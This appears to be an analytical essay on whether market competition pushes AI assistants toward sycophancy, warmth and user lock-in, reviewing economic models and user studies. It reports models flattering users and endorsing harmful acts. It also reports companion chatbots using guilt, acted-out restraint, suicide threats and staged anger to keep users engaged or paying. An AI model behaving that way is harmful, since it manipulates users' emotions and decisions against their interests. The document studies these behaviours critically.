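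*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) explains media slant without assuming that anyone enjoys it. A sensible reader who doesn't know how good a source is will take agreement with her own expectations as a sign of quality. Suppose a woman is 80% sure that her business plan is good. She thinks her assistant is equally likely to be an expert that always judges plans correctly or a guesser that answers at random. If it approves of the plan, her estimate of the chance that it is an expert rises from 50% to 62%. If it criticises the plan, her estimate drops to 29%. A company that wants her trust therefore has a reason to make its assistant approve even when the plan is bad.

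This reverses when she finds out how the plan turned out. If it fails after the assistant warned her, she raises her estimate of the chance that the assistant is an expert to 67%. If it fails after the assistant approved it, she knows that the assistant is not an expert. A company that cares only about how much she trusts its product therefore does better if the assistant honestly criticizes a bad plan, provided the chance that she learns the truth is above about one in three. Gentzkow and Shapiro's own model likewise predicts less bias when consumers receive independent evidence, and they find that competition between separately owned outlets can also reduce bias.

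How well assistants meet these conditions depends on the task. A programmer learns within minutes whether the code runs, and a cook learns by dinner time whether the recipe works. But a man whose café fails may blame the wet summer rather than the assistant's advice, and a woman whom an assistant has talked out of apologising to her sister will never learn how the apology would have gone. Reputation should therefore keep assistants fairly honest about code, but much less honest about relationships, business plans and unpublished novels.

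Rival assistants are also less likely than rival newspapers to expose each other's bad answers. A newspaper's competitors can read its story and contradict it, but an assistant gives its advice in private, so a franker rival can correct it only if the user asks both. In the business market, Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms relied on a single model in any given month, and that most of the others sent over 90% of their usage to one. People asking for personal advice probably have even less reason to consult two assistants about everything. Published tests of sycophancy can fill part of this gap, but a user can't learn from them whether her own plan was any good.

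### Variety and new entrants

*Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) describes a market in which platforms choose a model from a common pool and each group of users goes to the platform whose model it likes best. If every group prefers the same model, all the platforms may adopt it. Variety can survive when groups have different favourites, even if one of those models is much worse on average.

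In one of the paper's examples, the first model scores 0.90 with one half of the users and 0.35 with the other half, while the second scores 0.85 and 0.80. Two platforms choose different models. The platform with the first model wins only half the users, but it earns more from having them to itself than it would from switching to the second model and sharing all the users with its rival. If the first half wanted praise and the other half wanted candour, the market would split between flattering and frank products.

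A new model can undo the split. When Wei and colleagues add a third model that suits both groups reasonably well, both platforms switch to it, and users' average satisfaction falls from 0.85 to 0.84. The loss is small, and they built the example to show that such a loss can occur, not that it usually does. Adding platforms doesn't reliably help, since they may keep switching models without settling. Wei and colleagues also cite earlier work by Raghavan, who found that competition often reduces variety, though stronger competition can partly offset this.

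They also prove that if one group of users is large enough, it can be stable for every platform to offer that group's favourite. How large depends on how strongly people feel. If the largest group's preference for its favourite is as strong as any other group's preference for or against it, two-thirds of the market is enough. A 60% majority in favour of flattery would fall just short of that guarantee, so a frank product might survive.

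These results leave out prices, so they miss companies' main reason to keep apart on Hotelling's line. They also measure welfare by how much users like what they get, so enjoyable flattery counts as a benefit even when it does harm. Other formal work addresses the separate question of whether competition leads companies to build models that serve users' real interests.

Wei and colleagues propose ways for a newcomer to train a model to compete with the existing ones instead of aiming for the best average score. If the established assistants all flatter, a small company could use this approach to build one for people who can't stand flattery. It would have difficulty keeping those users, since any established company could add a frank setting and already has their history.

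## Do memory and attachment make it costly to leave?

To win customers from an established assistant, a frank newcomer has to make up for whatever they lose by switching. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, traces this loss to investments a customer has made in one seller and would have to repeat with the next, such as learning a program's menus or collecting an airline's miles. Someone who has spent a year telling an assistant about her job and family has made the same kind of investment.

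### A discount now, a higher price later

Suppose two identical assistants each cost $96 a year to run per user. A user picks one for the first year and can switch for the second, but switching would cost her $40 in time and lost history. Each company can charge new customers a different price, but neither can commit to future prices. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, solve this problem by starting from the second year.

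In the second year, the rival would charge her as little as $96. With the $40 switching cost, moving would cost her $136, so her current company can charge just under $136 and keep her. Both companies know in the first year that whoever wins her will earn $40 in the second, so they undercut each other until a new customer pays $56. At that price, the winner makes no profit over the two years, ignoring interest.

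| | Leaving is free | Leaving costs $40 |
|---|---|---|
| First-year price | $96 | $56 |
| Second-year price | $96 | $136 |
| Total | $192 | $192 |

She pays $192 either way. In this simplest version, that is true even if she doesn't foresee the price rise, because the companies do, and competition between them eliminates their gain from it.

Farrell and Klemperer think customers usually do worse than this. One reason is that a company can hardly set a price below zero, because that would attract people who take the money and leave. If a light user costs only $15 a year to serve, the same reasoning gives an opening price of −$25. The company can make the assistant free, but it still has $25 per newcomer to spend on competing with its rival. It might spend that on advertising, which does little for the customer, or on a more generous free service.

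A company that expects to profit later from a locked-in user might also try harder to please her at the start. In the earlier example with prices fixed at $20, each company would flatter users as long as the damage to its reputation cost it less than $2.40 per user. If every user it won were worth another $40 later, that limit would rise to $10.40. Lock-in can therefore make a company willing to flatter new users even when flattery considerably damages its reputation.

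Pleasing behaviour can also have a more lasting effect than a discount. A $40 discount stops influencing her once she has spent the money, but if a warm manner makes her fond of the assistant, her cost of leaving rises. If it rises from $40 to $50, the company can charge her $10 more in the second year.

Farrell and Klemperer point out that a seller can exploit locked-in customers through poor quality just as well as through high prices. Poor quality seems more likely for people who use an assistant for free, perhaps through tighter limits or a weaker model.

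The example assumes a separate price for newcomers. If old and new subscribers pay the same, each company has to balance profiting from existing subscribers against attracting new ones. Klemperer expects the company with the most customers to charge the most, which he calls the "fat-cat" effect. Its higher price makes it easier for smaller rivals to win newcomers. In one model Farrell and Klemperer describe, prices are also higher when the market grows more slowly. If assistants follow the same pattern, companies will treat users best while many people are still choosing their first assistant.

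### What a user would lose

How hard it is to leave an assistant depends on what has built up over months of use. Some of that is data, which can be saved in a file.

| What the user would lose | Example | Can a transfer tool carry it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stored facts | A nut allergy, or last year's business figures | Mostly |
| Working habits the assistant has picked up | It puts her reports in the order her manager likes | Partly, if someone writes them down |
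| The user's own skill with the model | He knows how much detail it needs and where it tends to slip | No |
| Emotional attachment | She would miss its jokes | No |

By the autumn of 2026, people could move stored facts fairly easily. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that most major chatbots let users download their conversations. Google and Meta accept chat files from other services, while Claude accepts a summary of what another assistant remembers. Gemini users can import both ZIP files of old chats and AI-written summaries, according to Google's *ICYMI* (2026), posted on 19 November. *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* (Shanklin, 2026) describes the move as simple if you know where to look. *換AI不用重教一次！Claude⇄ChatGPT雙向搬家* (蘇, 2026), a guide in the Taiwanese magazine Business Next, covers moves in both directions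 between ChatGPT and Claude, including "Skills", which are reusable instructions for a task. It warns that the options vary with the user's plan, device and account.

*The Memory Wars* called AI memory the most potent lock-in mechanism yet created. About a year later, users could export much of that memory in a ZIP file. A new assistant may not use the file well, and many people will never learn that they can export it. Still, the strong version of the claim looks wrong for stored facts alone.

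Suppose that facts and habits account for $15 of the woman's $40 cost of leaving, and attachment for the other $25. A tool that transferred all the facts and habits would cut that cost to $25, lowering the second-year price from $136 to $121 and raising the newcomer's price from $56 to $71. She would pay the same in total, but each company would have less to gain from winning her as a customer and less power over her afterwards. A company profits from a good import tool because it makes joining cheaper, but has no such reason to make its own exports complete.

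Working habits are harder to move. Tim O'Reilly, founder of the publisher O'Reilly Media, describes two contrasting experiences in *Differentiation and personality in AI models*. In one, he ran out of his allowance on Anthropic's Fable partway through a project to fine-tune a model, so he tried OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He had kept a file describing the project and his progress, along with the original and cleaned training data. He zipped everything and gave it to Sol, which carried on where Fable had stopped.

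But when O'Reilly turned some of his work with Claude into a skill that his colleagues could use, it worked better with his own context than with anyone else's. Part of what made it useful was in the accumulated history, and he had not managed to write that part down. He had also left many tasks in his personal Claude account because he had not worked out how to move their context to his company one, even though both were Claude accounts. His experience suggests that much of the difficulty comes from untidy records. People who document their projects as carefully as he documented his fine-tuning can leave more easily, but few will keep such records when they are planning meals or talking over a divorce.

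Users will have forgotten most of what they told an assistant. Someone thinking of leaving can't retell a year of conversations to a new assistant from memory, so without a download she starts with very little. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, argue that a company gains power over a user when it can search their whole shared past and she cannot. In one of their scenarios, a customer disputes a decision and the company cites archived conversations of which she has no copy. The paper is conceptual and offers no data on how often this happens. Dorri and Zwick expect the imbalance to matter most in long relationships that span several parts of a person's life, such as health, money and work.

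Becoming skilled with an assistant involves what Farrell and Klemperer call a learning cost. A person incurs it once for each product and can then switch back and forth without incurring it again, whereas the cost of returning rented equipment recurs with every switch. Anyone who already uses two assistants has done most of the learning for both.

The table defines attachment as a felt bond, but people also stick with products they feel no bond with. Farrell and Klemperer cite a study of breakfast cereal in which households behaved as if changing brands cost them $3.43, more than the price of any of the brands. They also cite psychological research showing that people come to prefer what they have already chosen. Users would show some of this loyalty even to an assistant without warmth or memory. To show that warmth or memory keeps users, a study would need to find that they stay longer than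 they would out of habit alone.

### How loyal are users?

For *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed 388 people about seven assistants in late 2025. Among the 170 active users with complete answers on this point, 82.4% had used at least two assistants in the previous six months, which economists call multi-homing, and 52.9% had used three or more. Awan and colleagues conclude that switching costs are negligible because a user can open another browser tab.

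That goes further than the figures allow. Using a second assistant shows only that it is easy to try a rival. Someone who has spent two years confiding in ChatGPT would count as a user of both if they also asked Gemini for a recipe. The respondents were also unusually keen on AI. Awan and colleagues recruited them mainly through technology forums on Reddit and professional networks, and nearly 80% used AI every day. People who use one assistant twice a week probably know less about the alternatives.

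Some users had changed their main assistant. Of 45 Claude users, 14 had switched from another product (11 of them from ChatGPT), compared with only 12 of 139 ChatGPT users. These figures cover users who switched to each product, so they don't show what share of ChatGPT's users left.

Awan and colleagues also asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%, which on a $20 subscription is $5 a month. They answered as follows:

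| Response to a 25% price rise | Share |
|---|---|
| Keep the current plan | 43.5% |
| Move to a cheaper plan | 21.7% |
| Switch to a competitor | 20.3% |
| Stop using AI tools | 14.5% |

The fifth who would switch apparently find leaving less of a burden than paying an extra $5 a month. People often don't do what they say they would in surveys, so the real share may be smaller. Lock-in may also be worth less to a company than it seems, because the people who would move to a cheaper plan could keep their history and any fondness they have for ChatGPT while paying OpenAI less, or nothing.

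The survey's largest difference concerns which assistant people used first. The 100 respondents who had started with ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5 on average, while the 39 who had tried another assistant first rated it 2.82. Awan and colleagues suggest that the first assistant sets a person's idea of what an assistant should be like, and that later ones seem worse by comparison. If that were the whole explanation, being first would be a very large advantage.

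The gap could also arise without anyone becoming loyal. Suppose two groups have opinions of ChatGPT spread evenly from 1 to 5, so that both average 3. The people who began with it have had years to leave. If everyone who would rate it 1 or 2 has done so, the remaining respondents average 4. The later arrivals still include people who dislike it and will soon stop using it, so they average 3. The groups now differ by a full point, although nobody has changed their mind. Later arrivals may also include people who prefer another assistant and keep ChatGPT as a spare. Awan and colleagues acknowledge that dissatisfied users may have dropped out and that a single survey can't establish the cause.

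A better test would follow people from their first week with an assistant. When a rival released something clearly better, researchers could check whether people with long histories left more slowly than newer users who had been equally satisfied. Without a comparison like this, the fourth step of the argument has a plausible and sound mechanism but little direct measurement. There is at least demand for long-term memory across conversations, the feature that would make leaving harder. It was the second most common request in the survey, named in 19 of 159 answers.

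### When a model changes or disappears

The clearest evidence of attachment comes from users' reactions when a company removed a feature or model. In February 2023 the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. Adult subscribers outside Italy also lost the feature, and some experienced this as a romantic rejection. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which many users found colder.

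Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues compared 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after changes to Replika and ChatGPT. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forum (Boles, 2026, *Chatbot attachment issues*). People wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become someone else. About 20% of the Replika posts that expressed this kind of loss also mentioned mental health, as did 15% of the ChatGPT ones. De Freitas cautions that his team analyzed language and did not diagnose anyone, and that people who post in these forums are probably heavier users than most.

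*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* recounts how De Freitas and colleagues tested whether angry posts reflect more than the annoyance that follows any bad software update. They asked Replika users how they would feel about losing their companion and other things they liked. The users didn't expect losing the companion to disappoint them much more than losing a favourite app or car. But they expected to mourn it more than any other technology, and the only loss they expected to mourn more was a pet's. They also felt closer to the companion than to anyone in their lives except a family member.

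In a similar study, ChatGPT users gave very different answers, ranking the assistant below every human relationship. The people who grieved for GPT-4o were therefore probably a minority with an unusually strong bond, and a company that studied its average user might have missed them.

*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) examined 150 posts, most of them from X, written in the first 48 hours after the change. Of the 74 in Japanese, 78% expressed attachment, compared with 38% of the 76 in English, where jokes and protest were more common. Only six posts in either language were mainly about how well the models performed. Naito found the posts by searching for the old model's name, so they came from people who cared enough to mention it. They are much better evidence of why those people were upset than of how many users were.

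OpenAI gave GPT-4o back to paying users within about a day, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. In November 2026 it set a retirement date for GPT-5.6, a model less than a year old. Fans complained that the replacement, GPT-6.2, was inferior (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). They may have meant that GPT-6.2 does some tasks worse, so their complaints are weaker evidence of a bond than posts about losing a friend. But the complaints suggest that people can get used to a model, and resent losing it, within months.

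These protests show that users can be attached to a model without being loyal to its maker. For the woman in the earlier example, the $40 cost of leaving consists of $25 of attachment and $15 of facts and habits. When the company retires her model, she loses the $25 whether she stays or leaves. A rival then has to be only $15 better to win her, or hardly better at all if she can export her history. She may even prefer the rival if its model sounds more like the old one than the official replacement does.

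ChatGPT's notes about a user are separate from the model, so a new model can use them after the old one is gone. Memory can therefore tie someone to a company through successive models, while attachment to a particular model lasts only as long as the company keeps offering it.

A company could respond by giving each new model the same manner as the last, or by keeping old models running for the people who love them. Either would preserve the attachment but might also preserve faults that the company ought to correct. The company could also encourage users to bond with a named character that stays the same while the models behind it change. Companion apps already do this, but Replika's users noticed at once when their characters changed.

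The posts about GPT-4o don't show how many people cancelled or started subscriptions. But OpenAI restored the model only for paying customers, which gave free users who were attached to it a reason to subscribe.

### Saying goodbye to a companion

Companion apps also pressure people who try to end a single conversation. In De Freitas and colleagues' audit of five companion platforms, some farewell replies appealed to guilt ("I exist solely for you, remember?"). In others, the character acted out physical restraint, such as grabbing the user's wrist.

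When the researchers tested such tactics on a sample of the general population, engagement rose significantly. The participants had not been selected for attachment to a companion, so the effect doesn't seem to require a long-standing bond. Ordinary politeness might be enough to produce it, since most of us find it hard to walk away from someone who is still talking. Longer conversations also don't guarantee loyalty, because a user might spend ten more minutes consoling a character and delete the app the next morning.

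De Freitas predicts that the tactics will work better on people who are already attached. For them, leaving means giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone who appears to need them. He proposes experiments that would strengthen people's attachment, for example through personalisation or repeated conversations, and then measure how much longer a needy farewell keeps them talking.

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI, for about an hour each. Nearly all were aged 18 to 25, and 13 also shared excerpts from their chats. One woman decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but its farewell made her doubt the decision. When she logged back in years later for the study, it told her it had missed her.

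Another woman tried to leave a possessive character on Character.AI, and it threatened to kill itself. The threat left her afraid to try another AI relationship, so it failed to keep her as a customer. A softer farewell gives users less to object to and may keep them longer.

Six of the 16 had their relationship with a general assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok. One told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying. It replied that because of this it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he began asking about its worries. The reply shows that chatbots outside companion apps can also discourage people from leaving. It doesn't prove that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to do this, because users can instruct a general assistant to play a partner.

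Some participants described how attachment led to payment. One woman's AI boyfriend would get angry and block her, and she had to win him back. The app limited free messages each day, and an argument used them up quickly, so she had to pay for more. A man who used Kindroid, another companion app, thought the $40 he spent was worth it because his companion helped his mental health. He had also tried to give the app up, but its characters' moving faces drew him back. Both users' payments would look the same in a company's revenue figures, even though she paid to end a quarrel that the product had started and he paid for something he valued.

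*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) draws on 3,930 Reddit posts that a classifier judged relevant to teenagers. It describes how subscriptions, memory limits and model changes can turn an emotional bond into technical and economic dependence. People felt guilt or grief even when they knew the companion was artificial. The researchers searched for posts about attachment and overuse, so their sample doesn't show how common such dependence is among teenagers who use these apps.

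Even romantic attachment does not always keep people with one product. Six of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants had ended their relationships, four of them within three months. Another participant, whose relationships had lasted one to two years, had used Replika, Nomi and Kindroid. He chose Nomi over Replika for its lifelike photos and was drawn to Kindroid because it would make explicit ones.

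## Do users prefer warm and flattering assistants?

Few users fall in love with an assistant, so step 3 of the argument depends mostly on what ordinary users like. Two 2026 papers on flattery seem to disagree about this. In one, people wanted to return to a chatbot that took their side, while participants in the other slightly preferred the less flattering of two chatbots.

### Agreement or condemnation

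In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Myra Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 AI models approved of what users had done or planned to do. The models responded to 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 accounts of quarrels in which a Reddit forum had judged the writer in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts. Overall, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

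That figure is a gap in percentage points. On the requests for advice, people affirmed the user 39% of the time, and the models averaged 48 points higher, more than twice the human rate. The Decoder reports that the gap ranged from 38 points for the least sycophantic model to 55 for the most. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of the quarrels and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

The quarrels are weaker evidence than they look. Cheng and colleagues chose only cases in which the forum had sided against the writer, so the human rate was zero by design. According to the 2025 preprint, the models had to choose between two verdicts. Random choices would have sided with the writer half the time, so the 51% rate could reflect poor judgement as much as flattery. The advice requests don't have this problem, but the count includes only replies that explicitly took a side, which for the median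 model was 885 of the 3,027.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how the sycophantic replies changed participants' answers in the first and third experiments.

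| Measure | Imagined quarrel | Own quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Trust in the chatbot's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in its integrity | +6% | +9% |
| Stated likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

In the live chat, the 13% is about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. In the second experiment, flattery also worked when the researchers told people that a human had written the reply, although people trusted the supposed human more than the AI.

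According to the preprint, the researchers told the sycophantic chatbot in the live chat to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The second chatbot therefore condemned even people who had behaved well. Someone who is told that leaving a party early was morally unacceptable may reasonably prefer a different chatbot, even if she doesn't like flattery. The imagined quarrels are a fairer test of frankness because the critical reply matched the forum's verdict.

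Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a neutral version. They had found that people often read neutral replies as mild approval. They also did not include a group without advice, so the experiments can't show whether consulting an ordinary chatbot leaves people less willing to apologise than thinking it over alone.

In one study from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people described a personal problem and had a short conversation about it with each of three unlabelled chatbots: one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged their reasoning. The researchers made the neutral chatbot by running GPT-4o's replies through a second step that removed any validation. Of the participants, 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the sycophantic chatbot, compared with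 the 33.3% expected by chance.

So people's preference for agreement doesn't depend on the alternative being insulting. Those who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. However, 45.4% preferred one of the two chatbots that did not take their side. This is slightly more than the 40% who disliked flattery in the earlier two-company market, although choosing a different chatbot doesn't mean disliking the flattering one.

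The harm looks smaller when the sycophantic chatbot is compared with a neutral one. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with the sycophantic version did not make people blame the other party more or consider that person's perspective less. They did not measure willingness to apologise, so the result doesn't directly contradict Cheng and colleagues, but it suggests that part of the difference between Cheng's two groups came from the chatbot that condemned people.

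### Adding flattery to an ordinary chatbot

For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann had about 1,500 Americans each make ten decisions from a set of 30, such as dividing money with a stranger, estimating a tax bill or choosing investments. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked for a few minutes with one of two chatbots. The first chatbot behaved much like ChatGPT. The second had the same instructions, plus one to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons.

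Both chatbots favoured the user's side. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to mention a consideration that supported the user's leaning than one that did not, and the more sycophantic chatbot was 59 percentage points more likely. In an average conversation, 62% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised were on the user's side, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one.

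Even so, the ordinary chatbot brought people's choices closer together. Without a chat, the choices of participants with opposite leanings differed by about one standard deviation (a measure of how widely choices vary). The ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Conlon and Schwardmann think it did so by raising points that people had neglected, since more than a third of the points it raised went against their leaning. On tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot also reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic chatbot left the gap about as wide as it was without any chat.

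Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% did not expect this result; they predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push choices further apart. For the argument about competition, the result means that a product can flatter its users and still improve their decisions. But users may lose the further improvement that a franker product would have brought, which is much harder for them to notice than a bad outcome.

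After each chat, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one or a different one for a later task. The researchers carried out one of these choices for 1% of participants, which gave everyone a small reason to answer carefully. The table compares the effect of extra flattery with that of a newer model.

| Measure | More flattery | GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
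| Usefulness, out of 5 | −0.06 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment, out of 5 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Chose the same chatbot again | −1.5 points | +5.6 points |

About 65% chose to keep the same chatbot, so a drop of 1.5 points is small. It is also not statistically significant by the usual standard, though the drops in usefulness and enjoyment are. The safest conclusion is that the extra flattery did not make the chatbot more popular.

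The newer model's advantage is almost four times as large, which suggests that people still respond to a better product. Participants did not know which model they had, and they preferred GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o's removal caused such protest in 2025. Part of that preference could be for GPT-5.2's manner, since the two models differ in more than ability.

The market shows little sign of moving towards the more sycophantic chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 54 other models. All of them leaned towards the user, but 35 were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and none came close to the more sycophantic one. The slight upward trend since 2024 is not statistically significant, and even if it continued, models would take about ten years to reach that chatbot's level.

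### A preference with a peak

The two papers compare different levels of flattery. Cheng and colleagues checked that their sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial products did, so it roughly matches the ordinary chatbot in the other experiment rather than the more sycophantic one. People preferred this ordinary flattery to condemnation in the first paper and to heavier flattery in the second. Both results follow if people's liking for an assistant rises with flattery up to some point and then falls.

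An invented curve shows the shape. Let s be the amount of flattery, from 0 for a chatbot that condemns the user to 100 for one that applauds everything, and suppose that the chatbot's appeal is

appeal = 100 − (s − 65)²/50.

| Chatbot | Flattery (s) | Appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Condemns the user | 0 | 15.5 |
| Neutral | 30 | 75.5 |
| Ordinary assistant | 60 | 99.5 |
| Ordinary assistant with extra flattery | 80 | 95.5 |

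Moving from condemnation to ordinary flattery raises appeal by 84 points, and moving from neutral to ordinary flattery raises it by 24. Increasing flattery further, from 60 to 80, lowers appeal by 4 points. An experimenter who made only the first comparison would conclude that people love flattery, rather than that they mildly dislike it, as the last comparison alone would suggest.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of flattery users like best. Their result is consistent with this but doesn't establish it. If the preference curve is symmetrical, people prefer whichever version is nearer the peak. In the example, they prefer the ordinary assistant to the more flattering one, but a company could still gain a little by moving from 60 to 65. The two chatbots in the experiment scored 29 and 59, so the peak could lie anywhere below the halfway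 point of 44. With only two levels of flattery tested, we can't tell whether a company that raised its score from 29 to 35 would win users or lose them.

The papers could also be reconciled without the curve if the best level of flattery depends on the task. Someone estimating a tax bill wants the right number, and encouragement takes up space in a reply of about two sentences. Someone describing a quarrel with her brother may want comfort as much as advice, so the best level could be low for taxes and high for quarrels. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people asked for the chatbot's help more often on complex tasks and those with a correct answer, and less often on moral ones, so they seem to have valued it mainly for information.

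The measures also differ. People who told a researcher they would use a chatbot again did not have to follow through, whereas the economists' participants had a small chance of being held to their choice. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test at least three levels of flattery on both kinds of task, using the same measure throughout.

Agreement is often deserved, so raters may be right to prefer an agreeable reply. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three public collections of human ratings. The replies people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often arose where agreement was appropriate.

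### Friendliness without extra agreement

An assistant can be warm without agreeing with the user, so the appeal of warmth needs a separate test. In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues used four versions of each reply, which were either warm or machine-like and either approving or critical. GPT-4o produced the warm versions by rewriting replies in the manner of a close friend while keeping their content. Whether a reply took people's side affected how good they thought it was and whether they would return, but the friendly tone had no significant effect on either.

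Friendliness may need more than one reply to have an effect. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They set the model's friendliness at five levels, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (intensely personal), by directly adjusting its internal activity. The friendlier versions joked, expressed emotion, talked about themselves and showed an interest in the user.

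Their results are the best direct evidence of a peak. People found the chatbot most engaging at a friendliness setting of +0.5 and liked it less at +1. On a 100-point scale, they rated the friendly versions an average of 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the cold ones, but no more helpful. The researchers did not set out to change how much the model agreed with people, but training models to be warm can make them more sycophantic, so the friendlier versions may also have agreed more.

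The friendly versions lost much of their appeal over time. They were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation but only 4 points more by the twentieth, because people had tired of the friendly versions and grown to like the cold ones more. If both trends had continued, the advantage would have disappeared after about eleven more conversations, or a little over two weeks, but the trial ended too soon to test this.

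But people's sadness at the end of conversations, a sign of attachment, grew over the month even as the novelty faded, and it grew faster with the friendlier versions. People who had talked with those versions also expressed more interest in AI companionship afterwards. A company might therefore keep a user who enjoys its assistant less than she did at first, so ratings of enjoyment may not reliably predict retention.

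The appeal of agreement may last longer. Ibrahim and colleagues had people discuss personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot twelve times over three weeks. People who used the sycophantic chatbot consistently found the conversations more helpful, and felt more understood as the weeks went by. The contrast with Kirk's trial is only suggestive, because the studies used different models and conversations, and the neutral chatbot was less validating than ordinary products.

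Kirk and colleagues also tested memory, the other trait in step 3, by giving half of the chatbots access to the user's earlier conversations. People noticed the difference, rating those chatbots 84 out of 100 for remembering them, compared with 33 for the rest, but they did not find them more engaging, likeable or helpful. The friendly versions without memory also seemed more personalised than the cold ones, so a warm manner may partly substitute for memory. Memory could still keep users by making it harder to leave, and it may matter more after a year than after a month. But there is less evidence that people enjoy memory for its own sake than the argument assumes.

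The companies' products have become friendlier. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 corresponded to a setting of 0.28, approaching the most popular level of 0.5. Together with the flat trend in sycophancy, this suggests that companies have been making assistants friendlier faster than they have been making them more sycophantic. The two studies used different models and scoring methods, and neither shows that competition was the cause.

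### Users who notice

Flattery might lose its appeal once people recognise it. People easily recognise strong flattery when asked to look for it. In an experiment in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher on sycophancy than restrained ones. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating for a highly sycophantic chatbot was higher than about 99% of the ratings for restrained ones. Uncritical agreement and fawning were much clearer signs of sycophancy than excitement was.

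People seem to be less alert to sycophancy when nobody raises the subject. When Cheng and colleagues asked participants to describe their chatbot in their own words, those with the sycophantic one called it "objective" or "fair" about as often as those whose chatbot had told them they were wrong. People who mistake agreement for impartiality have no reason to look for a franker product.

Praise is easier to notice than agreement, and combining them can reduce trust. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025), 224 people discussed driverless cars with one of four chatbots. Two of the chatbots complimented the user and two were neutral in tone. In each pair, one moved towards the user's opinion and the other kept to a balanced view. When a complimentary chatbot moved towards the user's opinion, people found it less authentic and trusted it less, but they trusted a neutral chatbot more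 when it did so.

In their experiment on tone, Cheng and colleagues similarly found that taking the user's side raised trust in a chatbot's integrity less when the reply was also warm. Together, these results suggest that a company could respond to complaints about flattery by cutting its assistant's compliments but leaving it just as likely to agree with users. The assistant would seem more honest without being so, and a critic who counted phrases like "great question" would record an improvement.

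Some users test whether an assistant is just agreeing with them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users in the second half of 2025. One person running a start-up gave ChatGPT weak business ideas, and it supported them all. Others posed as somebody else, asked the same question in two ways to see whether the answer changed, or compared the reply with Claude's or Gemini's.

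Some of these users rewrote their settings to demand criticism, some learned to skip the first sentence of every reply, and some moved to a rival assistant. One who switched to Grok was pleased when it called an offensive joke rude. Another lost all motivation for a project and quit after deciding that ChatGPT's confidence in it had been empty, so the harm came partly from the flattery and partly from finding out about it.

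About 9.5% of the discussion expressed negative feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour, and about 10% expressed positive ones. These figures may not reflect an even split in opinion, because the researchers searched for posts about flattery and counted emotional words in them. A post saying "I love how blunt it is now" could easily count as positive. The figures show that both reactions are common among people who discuss the subject online, but they are weak evidence about anyone else.

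### Differences between users

Some people notice the flattery and want it anyway. *'I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits'* (Caddy, 2026), a TechRadar feature, describes users who love the constant praise that Caddy finds annoying. On Reddit, some people who defended ChatGPT's validation were recovering from trauma or had little support from friends, and a few credited it with saving their lives. Validation may be the reason these people use the app, even if it irritates other users, such as programmers.

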